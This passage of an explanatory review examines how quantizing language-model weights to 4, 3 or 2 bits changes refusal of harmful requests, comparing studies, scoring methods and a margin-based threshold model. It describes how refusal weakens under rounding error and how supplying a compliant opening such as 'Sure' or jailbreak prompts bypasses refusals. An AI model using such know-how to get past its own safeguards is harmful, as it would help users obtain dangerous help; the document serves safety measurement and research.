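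The patch therefore shows that a 4-bit model can refuse almost as often as its original. It doesn't show what caused the loss, since extra safety training might improve a damaged model regardless of what damaged it.

The paper's patch for AWQ instead requires no training and keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits while quantizing the rest to 4. This brought attack success back to within about a point of the original model's under most sampling settings. Al Hakim and colleagues propose a similar method, which protects the weights that matter more for safety and fairness than for general ability. Both methods raise the average bits per weight, so their results show the value of protecting particular weights more than they show what a plain 4-bit model can do.

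Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, changed the objective of quantization instead of repairing the model afterwards. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. Before rounding, their method multiplies the weights W by a matrix T and the activations X by its inverse:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

At full precision the two changes cancel out, but the transformed numbers can be easier to round. Methods of this kind usually choose T to keep the quantized model's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second aim, to keep the output away from that of the base model, the version from before safety training. Their loss is

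L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_q) − α KL(p_base ‖ p_q)

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and p_chat, p_base and p_q are the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained, base and quantized models. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model gives the highest probability. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-trained and base models. The weight α is 0.75. The sample text is 128 Wikipedia passages and includes no safety data.

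The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety.

| Model | Original, 16 bits | GPTQ | Transformation with ordinary objective | Transformation with safety objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 35.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 36.9 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 38.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

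All the quantized models in the table have the same bit width, but their scores for Llama-3.1-8B differ by more than 23 points. Most of that difference comes from the transformation, which repairs models that could barely predict text after GPTQ. The safety objective adds another 0.3 to 2.6 points.

Even those small gains are uncertain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose and fell by a point or more as the researchers varied α and the number of tokens, and their main results use the settings that worked best for their method in those tests. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list. A model could do that well and still carry out a harmful request, so the scores don't measure how much refusal returned.

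### What bit width does decide

Bit width still matters because it sets the typical size of the rounding error. In Kaya's scaled versions, which keep the error's pattern fixed, the shift grows with the error's size. For the full 4-bit error, the fitted lines give a shift of +4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. An 8-bit error is about a seventeenth as large, so on the same lines it would shift either model by less than half a point, which is consistent with the small 8-bit shifts in the same study.

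At 4 bits, quantization error is large enough to change the refusal rate by several points, but whether the rate rises, falls or stays the same depends on the error's pattern. Bit width can therefore describe the risk across many builds, but it can't predict how any one build's refusal rate will change. The error at 3 bits is slightly more than twice as large as at 4 bits. Doubling the 4-bit error produced shifts of +10.7 and −17.8 points, but a real 3-bit build would also have a new error pattern, so its refusal rate could shift in either direction.

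## Does the sharp drop begin at 3 bits or at 2?

The answer depends on how researchers score the replies. Kadadekar tested six models at progressively lower bit widths, down to files labelled 3 and 2 bits. Keyword matching showed refusal collapsing at 2 bits in the two smallest models, but judges that read the same replies found no collapse at either width. At least one of those two models had also lost much of its general ability at 2 bits, so many of its replies that didn't count as refusals may have been nonsense rather than help with a harmful request.

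### Six models at 3 and 2 bits

Kadadekar used the llama.cpp formats Q3_K_S and Q2_K, and tested each file on the same mix of about 220 AdvBench requests and jailbreaks as the 4-bit files. Every file ran in the same program as its baseline, so these results, unlike those for AWQ and GPTQ, aren't affected by a change of software.

The table gives refusal rates in percent from Banterhearts. The baseline is the 16-bit model, or a Q8_0 file for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

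| Model | Keywords, baseline | Keywords, Q3_K_S | Keywords, Q2_K | Judge, baseline | Judge, Q3_K_S | Judge, Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 | 80.0 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 | 84.5 | 34.1 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 82.9 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 19.1 | 12.3 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
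| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 96.1 |

By keyword scoring, some models already refuse less often at 3 bits. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 13.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B's fell 8.6. Neither drop looks like chance. Even if each model's two totals came from unrelated sets of prompts, the 95% intervals would be about 7 to 20 points for Llama-3.2-1B and about 3 to 14 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B's rate fell 4.5 points, Phi-2's and Qwen2.5-1.5B's hardly changed, and Llama-3.2-3B refused far more often than before.

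Banterhearts concludes that five of the six models kept their refusal rates "within noise" down to Q3_K_S. This is weak evidence of stability because, by the project's own estimate, its refusal tests could reliably detect only changes of at least 18.3 points. A model could stop refusing a tenth of the requests it previously refused and still count as stable.

At Q2_K, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused little more than a third of the prompts, 57 and 50 percentage points below their baselines. The other four models' refusal rates ranged from 12.3 points below their baselines to 16.4 points above.

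Across the six models, the keyword shift averages −3.5 points at Q4_K_M, −1.7 at Q3_K_S and −19.6 at Q2_K. The average drop is smaller at 3 bits than at 4 only because of the large rise in Llama-3.2-3B. Without that model, the averages are −2.2, −5.7 and −26.8. On this measure, refusal weakens a little at 3 bits and drops sharply at 2.

By the judges' labels, the average changes for the same three formats were +0.3, +0.9 and −2.4 points. The largest judged loss at Q3_K_S was 3.6 points, in Llama-3.2-1B. The largest at Q2_K were 8.9 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8.4 in Mistral-7B. Losses of that size matter and exceed any the judges found at Q4_K_M, but they are far from a collapse.

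### The largest judged changes were increases

Kadadekar's summary gives the largest judged change in refusal as 8.2 points for Q3_K_S and 16.4 points for Q2_K. It doesn't show the direction of either change, so a reader could take both for losses. The 8.2-point change is an increase, with Phi-2's refusal rate rising from 70.0% to 78.2%.

Banterhearts gives 9.1 points as the Q2_K maximum, which matches another rise in Phi-2, from 70.0% to 79.1%. The 16.4-point figure is harder to trace because no model's judged rate in the full table changed by 16.4 points. Llama-3.2-3B's keyword rate did, rising from 76.4% to 92.7%, so the figure may come from the wrong measure. Either way, the largest change at each width was a rise in a model's refusal rate.

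The counts of rejected files are also a poor measure of refusal, because a file could be rejected for its bias or truthfulness scores as well as its refusals, and the study measured truthfulness with only 50 questions per build. Kadadekar rejected one Q4_K_M file, one of the six Q3_K_S files and three of the six Q2_K files. The other three Q2_K files went to manual review. Banterhearts gives stricter advice, calling Q2_K unsafe for every model tested, including the Llama-3.2-3B file that refused 92.7% of prompts by keyword matching and all of them according to the judge.

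### Refusals in new words, or nonsense?

The two scoring methods disagree most on the Q2_K builds, which matter most for this question. For Llama-3.2-1B, the keyword list classified 139 of 220 replies as non-refusals, while the judge classified only 5 that way. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the counts were 145 and about 38. More than a hundred replies from each build therefore contained none of the listed refusal phrases but were refusals according to the judge.

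The Qwen judge's result for Llama-3.2-1B deserves little weight because that judge is lenient. Gemma's judgments of Qwen2.5-1.5B did show some loss at Q2_K.

Neither judge had a label for incoherent replies. According to Kadadekar, the only labels for replies to harmful requests were refusal and compliance, so an incoherent reply had to get one of the two. The keyword list, by contrast, usually counts such a reply as a failure to refuse.

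The two instruments also agree less often as the bit width falls. Over 600 AdvBench replies per format, they agreed on 79.0% at Q8_0, 77.0% at Q4_K_M and 63.0% at Q2_K. At least one of them must make more mistakes at Q2_K, so part of the measured drop in refusal may be measurement error. Banterhearts attributes the lower agreement to garbled output, which neither instrument handles well.

Some indirect evidence fits that explanation for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In an earlier test from the same project, the model's Q2_K build lost 35 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 48 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. Guessing earns about 25% on either test, and losses that large would bring a model of this size close to that score. A model that impaired may have trouble writing either a clear refusal or useful instructions.

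The remaining refusals also changed in wording and length. In both collapsed builds, the most common opening was the same as at full precision, but its share of all refusals fell by more than 50 percentage points. Refusals became 74 tokens longer on average in Llama-3.2-1B and 162 tokens longer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Since replies stopped at 256 tokens, many of the Qwen build's refusals must have used most of that limit. These long replies could have been wordy refusals, repetition, or refusals that turned into answers.

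For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of replies without a refusal rises from 16% for the original to 66% for the Q2_K build when measured by the keyword list, but from 8% to 17% when measured by the judge. Even the smaller rise is a real deterioration, since the rate about doubles, but only the keyword figures would mean that the model mostly stopped refusing. Neither set of figures measures harmful compliance directly, because both could include incoherent replies.

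Kadadekar's published materials leave out the harmful text, so outsiders can't settle this by reading the replies. Someone with access could label a few hundred of the Q2_K replies by hand as refusal, harmful compliance or nonsense, which would do more to answer the question than using another automated judge.

### Steady averages can hide large changes

Phi-2's keyword rate barely moved at any width, ending 3.6 points below its baseline at Q2_K. A separate table in Banterhearts, apparently covering only the 100 plain AdvBench requests, shows a loss of 19 points. The model refused about 19 fewer of those requests but only 8 fewer of all 220 prompts, so it must have refused about 11 more of the 120 jailbreaks, which offset more than half of the loss.

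The same calculation for Llama-3.2-1B gives a loss of about 57 points on both AdvBench and jailbreak prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 56 points on AdvBench and about 45 on jailbreaks. So these two drops, if real, don't depend on which prompts the study included.

Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest exception to a steady decline. Its refusal rate, measured by keyword matching, rose from 66.4% at Q4_K_M to 95.0% at Q3_K_S. Banterhearts suggests either that the damaged model falls back on refusing everything or that its garbled text happens to match the refusal phrases.

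The second explanation looks doubtful. Kadadekar has a category for builds whose refusal rate rises by at least 5 points while quality falls by at least 5, but no build fit it. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rose by far more than 5 points, so its quality can't have fallen by 5 points or more. Badly garbled replies would normally have lowered it that much.

### How many bits are in a 2-bit file?

A drop at Q2_K isn't necessarily a drop at 2 bits. Banterhearts lists Q2_K at about 2.5 bits per weight, but the llama.cpp manual lists an average of 3.16 for Llama-3.1-8B. The average is probably higher still for the smallest models, because a larger share of their weights is in the table that represents the vocabulary. llama.cpp usually stores that table with more bits per weight than most other matrices.

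By the manual's averages, going from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_S removes 1.25 bits per weight, and going from Q3_K_S to Q2_K removes another 0.48. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate, measured by keywords, fell 10.5 points in the first step and 43.2 in the second. The rate therefore fell about ten times as fast per bit removed in the second step, while the average was still above three bits per weight.

The average, however, doesn't show how coarse the worst matrices are. Moving from Q3_K_S to Q2_K cuts the codes for most of the affected weights from 3 bits to 2, which roughly doubles their rounding error, but the matrices at higher widths raise the file's average. Kadadekar's Q2_K results therefore apply to models in which many weights have only four levels each and some of the more sensitive ones have more. Limiting every weight to four levels, which those results don't test, would presumably do more damage.

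These results also can't show whether format matters more than bit width. Banterhearts argues that it does, because 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less often than Q3_K_S files of the same models. But that comparison spans two programs, so it has the same weakness as the comparison with Q4_K_M.

### Rounding several weights at once

Ordinary rounding becomes very wasteful at 2 bits. On the four-level grid from −1 to 1, two neighbouring weights can take 16 combinations of values, but 12 of these put at least one weight at an extreme. If nearly all the weights lie close to zero, nearly all pairs use only the other four combinations.

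Vector quantization avoids this by rounding groups of weights together. It replaces each group with the number of the closest entry in a list of typical groups, called a codebook. With 4 bits for a pair, the codebook still has 16 entries, but they can lie wherever real pairs are common. For example, the ordinary grid rounds the pair (0.12, −0.08) to (0.333, −0.333), which is 0.33 away. A codebook with an entry at (0.10, −0.10) reduces the error to 0.03 with the same number of bits. Rare pairs far from any entry have larger errors.

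Practical methods use larger groups. If eight weights share one 16-bit code, each weight takes up 2 bits and the codebook can have 65,536 entries. AQLM learns its codebooks from the model and can represent a group as the sum of entries from several codebooks. QuIP# first mixes the weights so that none is much larger than the others, then uses a fixed codebook based on a regular eight-dimensional pattern.

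A learned codebook takes up space too. With 65,536 entries of eight 16-bit numbers, it needs about 8.4 million bits. That adds half a bit per weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and two bits per weight in a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which doubles the nominal width of 2 bits. Large learned codebooks therefore suit large models better than small ones. A fixed codebook shared by all matrices largely avoids this overhead.

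The best method for preserving safety may depend on the bit width. AWQ tends to do well at 4 bits, while AQLM does better at 2. If a model loses its refusals at 2 bits under a method designed for 4, that is therefore weak evidence that 2 bits are too few to preserve them. The Q2_K files use a conservative form of ordinary rounding, with a scale and an offset for each small group of weights, and an AQLM build of Llama-3.2-1B might not lose the same refusals.

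### Large models with even lower labels

Much larger models seem to keep refusing at widths where the small ones fail. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes tests of several open models, including Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, at a range of widths. The quantized models still refused harmful requests and didn't start refusing harmless ones, so they weren't declining everything.

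The underlying paper, *QuantiBias* (2026), is mainly about stereotyping in longer answers, but it likewise found that the refusal rate in short exchanges stayed flat as bit width fell. An independent judge model found a stereotype in roughly a quarter of the quantized models' open-ended answers, even at widths where the usual short tests showed no problem. Ferrara is less sure that the rate of stereotyping rises with compression, because the trend depends on which judge scores the answers.

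Ferrara gives one sentence of output from a build labeled 1-bit, an intelligible claim about women's emotional intelligence in reply to a prompt in Russian. It shows that the build could produce more than random text, though one sentence isn't a measure of coherence. Kadadekar gives no comparable example for the Q2_K files.

The 1-bit label probably understates how many bits the build contains. According to *QuantiBias*, the mixed-width Qwen builds contain 11% to 40% more bits than their names imply. If the 1-bit build is one of these, it averages between 1.1 and 1.4 bits per weight, which is still less than half the average of a Q2_K file.

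According to Ferrara's article, labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. This conflicts with the paper in size and direction, since a file with more bits than its label implies is less compressed than it seems. The paper's range is better to use because it comes from measuring the files.

Model size is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference. The models that lost most of their keyword refusals at Q2_K have 1.2 and 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the four with 2.8 to 7.6 billion did. Qwen3.6-27B is about four times as large as the biggest of those four. But the model generation, quantized files, prompts and scoring also differ between the tests. Testing small and large models from one family in the same formats would separate the effect of size from these other differences.

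*QuantiBias* is a counterexample to the idea that every model has a limit at 2 bits, though its tests don't show that very low widths are safe. Requests in short exchanges may be so easy to refuse that even a damaged model refuses them, so Kaya's jailbreak prompts would be a more sensitive test of a 1-bit build.

### Does general ability fail at the same width?

*Q-resafe* found larger safety losses in quantization methods without retraining, and attributes them to those methods' limited ability to preserve the model's capacities in general, including safety. If that is right, refusal should start to fail at about the same bit width as other abilities.

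With most methods, those abilities hold up at 4 bits and start to decline at 3. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B from *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate* (2026). Accuracy is an average over standard tests that give the model no worked examples. The conversation score is from MT-Bench, where a judge marks replies out of 10. The original model scored 67.8 for accuracy and 7.5 for conversation.

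| Method | Accuracy, 4 bits | Accuracy, 3 bits | Conversation, 4 bits | Conversation, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 66.6 | 59.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| AWQ | 67.1 | 63.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| QuIP | 66.7 | 64.7 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| GPTQ | 65.6 | 40.4 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The 3-bit builds quantized weights in groups of 64, and the 4-bit builds in groups of 128. The smaller groups should have helped the 3-bit builds, so these results probably understate the effect of going from 4 bits to 3.

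Round-to-nearest quantization at 3 bits lowered the conversation score from 6.7 to 2.6 for coding and from 6.6 to 3.1 for mathematics, but only from 8.0 to 7.4 for writing. A model like this can still write fluent prose, so it could presumably still write a refusal, or a harmful reply that needs no careful reasoning.

The 3-bit GPTQ build was broken. It scored about 1 out of 10 in every kind of conversation, yet its perplexity was 8.33, better than the 11.02 of the round-to-nearest build, which could still hold a conversation. A developer who checked only perplexity would have picked the GPTQ build. On a refusal test, a build like this would probably give few recognisable refusals and very little harmful help, so someone counting refusals by keyword could conclude that safety had collapsed when the model can hardly answer anything.

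Scores fall much more steeply between 3 and 2 bits. *Any-Rate* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen2.5-3B, using eight tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Three established methods averaged between 50.9% and 51.7% at 3 bits, but only 25.0%, 33.3% and 36.0% at 2 bits. Guessing would score about 22%, because five of the tests are multiple-choice. The paper's own method did best at 2 bits, with 39.3%, and reached 47.5% at 2.5 bits.

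Scores differed between quantization methods by less than a point at 3 bits but by 11 points at 2 bits, so bit width is a much poorer guide to a model's condition at 2 bits than at 3. Results at 2 bits also varied by task. School arithmetic scores fell from between 35% and 41% at 3 bits to less than 4% at 2 bits with every method. On PIQA, which asks the model to choose the more sensible of two everyday actions, models quantized with two of the three established methods still scored about 69%, down from 76% or 77%.

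Refusing a blunt request may be more like the everyday-choice test than the arithmetic test, since a few opening words can be enough to refuse. Giving correct instructions for something complicated is harder. A model near 2 bits could therefore lose the ability to give competent harmful help before it loses the ability to refuse. This is a guess, because none of these capability tests included harmful requests.

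Kadadekar measured quality and refusal in the same builds, and the results support *Q-resafe*'s explanation at Q2_K but not above it. Across all the builds, changes in BERTScore, the study's main quality score, correlated weakly with changes in keyword refusals (+0.12). Without the Q2_K files, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.20). Quality and refusal mostly fell together in the Q2_K files of the two smallest models. Neither file met Kadadekar's definition of a build whose refusal rate drops while quality holds. This implies that both lost more than 5 points of BERTScore, so an ordinary quality check would have had a fair chance of catching them.

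Three other GGUF files did count as cases, or near-cases, of refusal falling while quality held.

| Build | Shift in BERTScore | Shift in refusal, keywords | Shift in refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The definition requires a loss of at least 10 points, and none of the three builds loses that much by the judge's labels. Kadadekar reports that relabelling by Claude changed none of these classifications. That is hard to reconcile with the judged rates, unless Claude's stricter labels more than doubled the loss in two of the three builds.

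The Llama-3.2-1B file is still the best evidence of a problem that starts at 3 bits. The judge counted all of its full-precision replies as refusals, so the eight Q3_K_S replies not counted as refusals were all losses. This judge tended to be lenient, but a split of eight losses to no gains would still occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The general quality score had not fallen.

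## Why might refusal fall suddenly when error grows steadily?

Each bit removed roughly doubles the typical rounding error, with no jump at any width. Refusal can still fall suddenly because a model that always picks the most probable token either refuses a request or doesn't. Rounding error can remove most of the model's preference for refusing without changing any replies, and a little more error can then change many of them.

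### A threshold model

Suppose a model refuses a request when its preference for refusing exceeds its preference for complying by a margin m. One possible unit for m is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so that m = 1 means refusing is 2.7 times as probable as complying. Rounding adds noise to the margin, with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of s. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of losing the refusal is

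P(lost) = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In the table, s is 0.4 at 4 bits and scales with the grid step at the other widths. These numbers are illustrative and aren't fitted to any real model. In the last column, the requests' margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so they average 1.

| Bit width | Noise s | Lost if m = 0.4 | Lost if m = 1 | Lost if m = 2 | Lost if m is spread from 0 to 2 |
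|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.6% | 0% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 32% | 12% | 1% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 42% | 31% | 16% | 32% |

With a margin of 1, the model keeps nearly all its refusals at 4 bits but loses an eighth of them at 3 bits, although the noise only doubles. A weaker refusal, with a margin of 0.4, is already at risk at 4 bits, while a stronger one holds until 2 bits. A model's refusals could start to fail at any of these widths, depending on their margins in the original model.

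*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) derives the same formula for refusal, although it concerns the cache of processed text rather than the weights. The chance of losing refusal is about 5% when the margin is 1.65 times the noise, and about 25% when it is 0.67 times the noise. The noise only has to grow about 2.5 times between these two points, so most of the fall in refusal can happen within little more than one bit.

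The fall is sudden only if most requests have similar margins. When the margins are spread evenly down to zero, as in the last column, some refusals are always close to failing, and the losses grow roughly in proportion to the error. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found similar steady growth for ordinary text when it compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals, token by token. For small errors, the share of positions where the most probable token changed was roughly proportional to how far the margins had moved.

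A model that firmly refuses blunt requests would lose almost no refusals at first. Kaya cites a related result from Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that random changes to a model's weights leave its average safety intact if the weights stay within a "basin" around the original.

### Which decisions does rounding change?

The threshold model predicts that 8-bit rounding will change only the closest decisions and that coarser rounding will also change some that are less close. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found this pattern in Clef-flash, a model that answers questions by choosing among options. Most of the answers that changed were to the 16.3% of questions on which the reference version gave its top answer a probability below 0.7.

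| Quantized version | Share of changed answers from questions below 0.7 | Highest original probability of an answer that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 100% | 0.663 |
| FP8 | 98% | 0.867 |
| Q4_K_M | 90% | 0.941 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 86% | 0.969 |

The 4-bit format NVFP4 changed a few confident answers, 11 of the 18,125 to which the reference version had given a probability of at least 0.9.

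*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests the formula on reward models, which score replies to train other models to prefer better ones. The margin is the difference between two replies' scores. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed preferences had a margin of less than twice the noise. The formula predicted somewhat more changes than occurred. The paper limits its bound to reward models that give a single score, so applying it to refusal would require a separate test.

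Kaya summarises one study that did look at refusal, Razan and Shivam's *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (2026). They compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding error and measured the margin at the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model. But the noise model predicted too few of the changes, so real rounding error did more damage than random noise in this comparison.

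The choice of requests also affects how many decisions are close to the boundary. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a small model that makes decisions without generating text. On test items similar to its training data, 4% of decisions had a margin below 1, compared with 59% on public test sets. According to the paper, this explains much of why the same quantization recipe changed more decisions on the public sets. Refusal tests could differ from each other in the same way. Most models refuse a blunt AdvBench request by a wide margin, but a jailbreak prompt that works half the time must be close to the boundary for many models.

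*QuantiBias* uses this argument to explain why its low-bit models kept refusing while they produced more stereotypes in long answers. Safety training directly reinforces refusing openly harmful requests, so those refusals should have wide margins. A long answer involves many decisions with narrower margins, and any of them can go wrong.

### Noise, shrinkage or a shift?

Rounding might do more than add noise. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied 16 language models and found that quantization shrinks margins. As *Sirius-Tiamat* describes it, their fit is

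m′ ≈ c m + b

where m′ is the margin after quantization and c is usually below 1. The fit predicts how often decisions change in the 16 models. According to Kaya, Wu and colleagues also found that quantization affects different kinds of decision to different degrees.

Shrinkage alone can't remove a refusal. If c is 0.7 and b is zero, every positive margin gets smaller but stays positive, so the model keeps refusing, although noise can overturn the refusal more easily. A negative b subtracts the same amount from every margin and can push the small ones below zero even without noise.

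Shrinkage matters most for the wide margins that protect refusals at low bit widths. With a margin of 4 and the illustrative noise of 2.0 at 2 bits, the chance of losing the refusal is 2.3% from noise alone. Adding a downward shift of 0.3 raises it to 3.2%, and shrinking the margin to 0.7 of its original size instead raises it to 8.1%. For a margin of 1, the shift and the shrinkage have the same effect because both leave a margin of 0.7.

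*Sirius-Tiamat* found no shrinkage in its own model. Plotting each margin after quantization against the margin before gave a slope of 1.00 at 8 bits and 0.99 at 6 bits. The paper describes the damage as a downward shift with growing noise, and its line predicted the share of changed decisions to within 1.3 points at every bit width. Felicio found no general downward push. Where the top two tokens were nearly tied, compression reduced the margin about as often as it increased it (the median share of reductions was 50.4%).

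Felicio's result is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues. A 30% reduction takes 1.2 off a margin of 4 but only 0.03 off a margin of 0.1, which ordinary noise would hide. A test restricted to near-ties could therefore miss shrinkage that was obvious at larger margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* is harder to reconcile, though its small decision model may respond differently from a language model.

In the simple threshold model, noise that is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it can remove at most half of a model's refusals, however large the noise is. A downward shift in the margins also removes that limit. By keyword matching, the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B lost about three fifths of its refusals. If that count were right, the margins must have shifted down, but the judge's labels showed hardly any loss.

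The limit also disappears when there are more than two possible replies. In Felicio's tests, 2-bit rounding changed the most probable token at 94% to 100% of positions, far more than half, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens and large errors can make any of them the most probable. A different token doesn't have to mean a different decision, since "I can't" and "I'm sorry" both begin a refusal.

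The threshold model also doesn't specify whether the noise is separate for each request. Suppose every request has a margin of 1 and a 12% chance of losing its refusal, as at 3 bits in the table. If each request gets its own noise, every build loses about 12% of its refusals. If all requests share the same noise, 12% of builds lose every refusal and the rest lose none. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the result is very different for someone who downloads a single build.

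In Kaya's experiments, reversing the sign of a build's rounding error reversed the estimated shift, which suggests that the error is partly shared across requests. Independent noise would do about the same damage with either sign. A more realistic version of the model would give each build its own b, positive in some builds and negative in others, and add separate noise for each request.

### The first words of a reply

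Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends mostly on a reply's first few tokens, so supplying a compliant opening bypasses it in open models at full precision. Once a reply begins with "Sure", the most likely continuation is often an answer.

Kaya's forced-start results show how few opening tokens can affect whether a reply is harmful. The first three columns of figures give the share of harmful replies from the original model when Kaya supplied zero, two or eight opening tokens. The last three, calculated from the published counts, give the share of prompts whose label differed between the original and the 4-bit build.

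| Model | Harmful, 0 tokens | Harmful, 2 tokens | Harmful, 8 tokens | Label changed, 0 tokens | Label changed, 2 tokens | Label changed, 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6% | 10.9% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 29.0% | 30.6% | 3.4% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 8.0% |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the first two tokens did nearly all the damage and the next six added little. Qwen3-4B resisted longer.

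The last three columns support the idea of a margin. The requests and the rounding error in each 4-bit build stayed the same however many tokens of a compliant opening Kaya supplied. The opening only brought the models closer to the boundary, and the same error then changed many more labels. Changes in opposite directions sometimes nearly cancelled out. With two tokens supplied, 51 of Llama-3.2-3B's replies stopped being harmful and 53 became harmful.

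Qwen2.5-3B's results also show that a margin measured at the first token can miss differences that arise later in the reply. Its 4-bit build gave more harmful replies than the original even when both started with the same eight tokens. A model that has begun to comply can still switch to a refusal, and this build seems to have done so less often.

Quantization can weaken refusal without making a model less sure of its first word, so that uncertainty may not give a reliable early warning. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), which describes the internal measurements behind Kadadekar's paper, measured the entropy of the first token on 100 harmful prompts. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. AWQ raised it in four of five models and GPTQ lowered it in five of six, yet all 11 builds had refused less often than their baselines. In Llama-3.2-1B, entropy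 rose by 0.07 with AWQ and fell by 0.39 with GPTQ, and both builds had lost more than 60 points of keyword refusals.

The original model's entropy looks too high. At full precision, Llama-3.2-1B had an entropy of 2.47, equivalent to choosing among about 12 equally likely first tokens. But the same model refused 94% of requests in Ollama, and most of those refusals opened the same way, so its first-token entropy should be lower. The measuring script may have given the model the bare request without the chat template, which is also a possible cause of the large losses in these builds. If so, the entropy figures describe how the models continue a piece of text and have little to do with refusal.

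### A direction for refusal

The activations at each layer of a language model form a list of thousands of numbers. This list can be treated as a point in space, and a change in it as a movement in some direction. To estimate the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified, Banterhearts averaged the activations for 100 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for 100 harmless ones.

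Quantization barely changes the refusal direction. Kadadekar found this even in the AWQ and GPTQ builds with the largest losses. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the original direction and the one in 8-bit and AWQ models.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even if the direction stays stable. Suppose harmful requests average 5 along the direction, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses anything above 2.5. If quantization moves every request down by 3, the averages become 2 and −3. The direction and the difference between the averages are unchanged, but the average harmful request now falls below the threshold.

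The estimated direction may also reflect something other than refusal. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction intact. The paper notes that a quantized model could likewise recognise a request as dangerous and still comply. Subtracting activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones could pick up that recognition, which would explain why the direction looks intact in a model that has stopped refusing.

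Kaya avoided the first problem by measuring each prompt's position along the original model's direction just before the model generated its next token. If this position controls refusal, it should fall in Qwen2.5-3B, which gave more harmful replies under a forced start, and rise in Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, change in position | Qwen2.5-3B, shift in harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, change in position | Llama-3.2-3B, shift in compliance |
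|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | −0.80 | +6.2 | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Error with sign reversed | +0.13 | −3.0 | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| Half-size error | −0.36 | +2.7 | – | −5.8 |
| Double-size error | −2.16 | +10.7 | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 | – | −16.0 |

The first two rows fit the prediction in both models, but there are serious exceptions. MXFP4 moved Qwen2.5-3B most of the distance that the ordinary 4-bit build did, but did not make it more compliant. One of the random-noise versions did the same, with a change of −0.66. On jailbreak prompts without a forced start, the ordinary 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B moved even further, by −1.42, and its compliance did not change significantly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the double-size error caused the largest fall in compliance but moved the position in the direction opposite to the prediction.

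Across all builds, the correlation between position and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.047). Both are negative, as expected, but the Llama correlation would not be significant after correction for two tests. Kaya concludes that the position doesn't predict a shift in behaviour.

### Neurons linked to safety

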